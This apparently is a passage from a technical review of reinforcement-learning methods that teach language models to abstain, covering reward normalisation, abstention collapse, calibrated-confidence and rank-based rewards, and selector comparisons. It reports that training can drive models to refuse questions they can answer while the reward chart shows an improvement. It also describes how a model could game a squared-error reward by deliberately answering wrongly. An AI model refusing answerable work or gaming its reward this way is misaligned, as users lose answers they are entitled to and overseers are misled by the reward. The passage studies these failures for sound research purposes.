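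Once abstaining scores better than an error, raising its reward further does little to make a model more cautious. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards for abstaining. At −1, the same score as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases up to 0 changed it little and not always in the expected direction. In their main experiments, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave coverages within five percentage points of each other in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, coverage rose from 38 to 46 per cent as the reward for abstaining increased.

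The way the training algorithm, GRPO, normalises rewards is probably part of the explanation. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of five responses are wrong, earning −1 each, and two abstain. If abstaining earns 0, the normalised scores are 1.22 for each abstention and −0.82 for each error. If abstaining earns −0.9, the scores are the same, because the division cancels the size of the gap. The gap disappears only if abstaining also earns −1, and training on this group then no longer favours abstaining. The exact reward for abstaining therefore matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions.

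Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive a similar result for models that rarely answer. Each group of sampled responses then contains at most one answer, and that answer's normalised score depends only on whether it is right, whatever the penalty for errors. The effective penalty is therefore always 1, and the effective confidence threshold is 50 per cent. A developer who sets the penalty at 4.5 wants the model to abstain below 82 per cent confidence, but training pushes it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent.

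In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the intended threshold. If every response in a group is an answer, a higher τ lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the mean removes the change, even without the division. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from groups in which it sometimes abstains.

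### When a model stops answering

Che and colleagues also predict a more extreme outcome, in which the model ends up declining questions it can answer. They treat the decision as a gate at the start of the response. The model answers with probability p, which rises with a logit v. If its answer would be correct with probability q and an error costs λ, answering is worth m = q − λ(1 − q) on average. For a single question, training changes v at a rate of

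p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The second term in the brackets is the anchor, a standard penalty that pulls the model back towards its original logit v₀ with strength β. Both terms are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Once the model has almost stopped answering, the reward therefore has very little effect on it, and so does the anchor that should pull it back.

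If every question had its own logit, this would only slow training down, and with a weak anchor the model would still end up close to Chow's rule. But questions share the model's parameters. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. The expected reward for answering is 0.45 on the first group and −3.4 on the second, or about −1.5 overall. Training lowers the part of the logit that all questions share, so the model stops answering both groups. Its average reward rises from −1.5 to 0, and the training chart shows an improvement.

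In simulations with these two groups, when the model had a strong signal of which group a question belonged to, the best policy answered 47 per cent of questions, but the trained policy answered none. With a penalty of 1, answering everything was worthwhile on average, and the trained policy did not collapse into always abstaining.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a first token that meant either "answer" or "refuse". On 500 questions that the model could answer and that were not in the training data, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three training seeds gave the same result.

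A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. By the end, its median probability of answering was back to 1, although the mean was only 0.65. A developer with a normal training budget would probably have stopped long before it recovered.

This is strong evidence against training a first-token gate with heavy penalties on mostly hard questions. It doesn't fully explain the narrow ranges that Zhang and colleagues observed, since their TruthRL models still answered between 19 and 92 per cent of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL uses a penalty of only 1, and that answering may earn more reward on average than abstaining in its training data, so their theory doesn't predict a collapse there. They also built their question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and did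 not test free-text refusals.

### Rewarding a confidence instead

One way to keep coverage adjustable is to state the threshold in the prompt and vary it during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B on maths problems with the penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues propose. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the stated threshold, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

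They replaced the instruction with a confidence p that the model writes alongside its answer, and the system abstains if p is below the user's threshold. To find a suitable reward, they took the reward that the model would earn at each threshold and averaged it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is

2py − p² = y − (p − y)².

The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence, p. If the true chance of success is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. The model no longer has to learn a different policy for every threshold, and the operator can choose the threshold after training.

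Che and colleagues recommend the same kind of repair, because a model that reports a confidence for every question has no gate that can close. They add that the reward for correctness must have more weight than the squared error, and they used a weight of 2. Without a reward for correctness, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success could improve its score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0. With equal weights, as in the formula above, the expected reward of a calibrated model is q², which is almost flat near zero, so small improvements barely raise the reward of a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

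In their tests, a linear readout from the hidden state at the end of the prompt supplied the confidence, so a system could use it before generating an answer. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47 to about 80 per cent on questions that the model could mostly answer, and accuracy and calibration also improved. Training can therefore improve a first-step decision even if the threshold stays outside the model.

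A system that abstains at a fixed coverage needs good ordering more than calibration. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, accordingly turned the area under the risk-coverage curve into a reward. They pool the responses to many questions and rank them by the confidence that the model states after each answer. A response earns its weight if it is correct and loses it if it is wrong. Among N responses, the one ranked r-th from the bottom has the weight

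1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

With four responses, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. An error at the top of the ranking is penalized about eight times as heavily as one at the bottom, so the model does better when it reserves high confidence for answers that are probably right. In practice, each ranking contained 1,536 responses.

Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA with the rank-based reward had an AURC of 0.44 on that dataset, compared with 0.51 when the reward was based on correctness and squared error and 0.56 when it was based on correctness alone. At 10 per cent coverage, its selective accuracy was 66.0 per cent, compared with 53.5 and 45.5 per cent for the other two. It was less well calibrated than the model trained with squared error, as expected, because its reward uses only ranks. Like the AURC, the reward is also sensitive to confident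 errors, so a few mislabelled questions could strongly affect training.

The same model did less well on medical exam questions when the researchers set a target of 75 per cent accuracy. It met the target with 78.9 per cent accuracy but answered only 3.0 per cent of the questions, about 38. The model trained on squared error missed the target, with 72.2 per cent accuracy on about 18 questions. These samples are too small to establish that one method is more reliable than the other.

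### Better answers or better abstention

A model trained to abstain may have lower risk because it has learned which questions to decline, or because the training also made its answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by following each question from the model's state before training to its state afterwards. Let r₀ be the original error rate when answering everything and c the coverage. Then

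risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Answering ability, G_ans, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two systems based on it each answer 70:

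| | Separate selector, original model | Model trained to abstain |
|--|--|--|
| The 60 originally right | 54 right, 6 declined | 52 right, 2 wrong, 6 declined |
| The 40 originally wrong | 16 wrong, 24 declined | 6 right, 10 wrong, 24 declined |
| G_dis | 24/30 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| G_ans | 0 | (6 − 2)/70 = 0.06 |
| Risk | 16/70 = 23% | 12/70 = 17% |

The trained model has the lower risk, but it is no better at choosing which questions to decline. The measure is limited because it scores abstentions against the questions the original model would have got wrong, some of which the trained model might now answer correctly.

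The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.3 per cent. A selector using the original model's token probabilities reached 59.5 per cent, but one using semantic entropy reached 84.6 per cent. TruthRL's remaining advantage was in answering, where it gained 5.1 points on average.

If the benefit comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a selector. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewarding correct answers with 1 and everything else with −1. They then fitted a probe to the hidden state at the end of the finished response, and released the answers it scored highest. They compared this with three kinds of abstention training, all starting from the same models and data. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to follow each answer with a statement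 that it is sure or unsure, depending on whether the original model was right. UCPO uses the same three outcomes as TruthRL but adjusts the training signal for abstentions as it goes, to prevent answer rates from collapsing. The mean risks at matched coverage were:

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Probe on the original model | Accuracy training, then a probe |
|--|--|--|--|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
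| TruthRL, mean of three rewards | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Training for accuracy and then using a probe gave a mean risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 points lower than UCPO and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than a probe on the original model, so their abstention training was not worth doing on these questions.

The result against TruthRL was much closer, with the combined method winning 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the two instruction-tuned models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also added a probe to TruthRL to filter its answers. This sometimes beat the combined method at low coverage, but the probe can't raise coverage, because TruthRL produces no answer to filter when it abstains.

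Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama it often made token probabilities, semantic entropy and the model's own assessment of its answers less informative about errors. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator who updates a model should therefore refit the selector too, which requires new answers already marked as correct or incorrect.

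Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They trained a separate copy of the model to judge whether an answer was correct, and used it to filter the original model's answers. With this filter, the model answered 30.9 per cent of TriviaQA questions with a risk of 14.5 per cent. When they instead asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the reply, it answered 20.2 per cent with a risk of 23.0 per cent. A model trained with the best of four versions of reinforcement learning answered 27.6 per cent with a risk of 22.1 per cent, but results varied too much between training runs to rank the four versions.

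The selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used only 504, so the experiment doesn't show that selection is better in principle. Selectors can be quick to train, though, since three took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs. On Natural Questions, which was not in either method's training data, both methods scored below a system that declines every question.

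These comparisons don't settle when to decide, because both approaches that Zhang and colleagues tested decide late. The TruthRL models reasoned before writing "I don't know", and the selectors need a finished answer, which can take up to 2,048 tokens with Qwen3-8B. A decision made outside the model can come earlier, since the circuit-based classifier of Nguyen and colleagues uses only the prompt. An operator could likewise fit a probe to the prompt of an accuracy-trained model, but Zhang and colleagues did not test how much of the advantage would remain without the answer.
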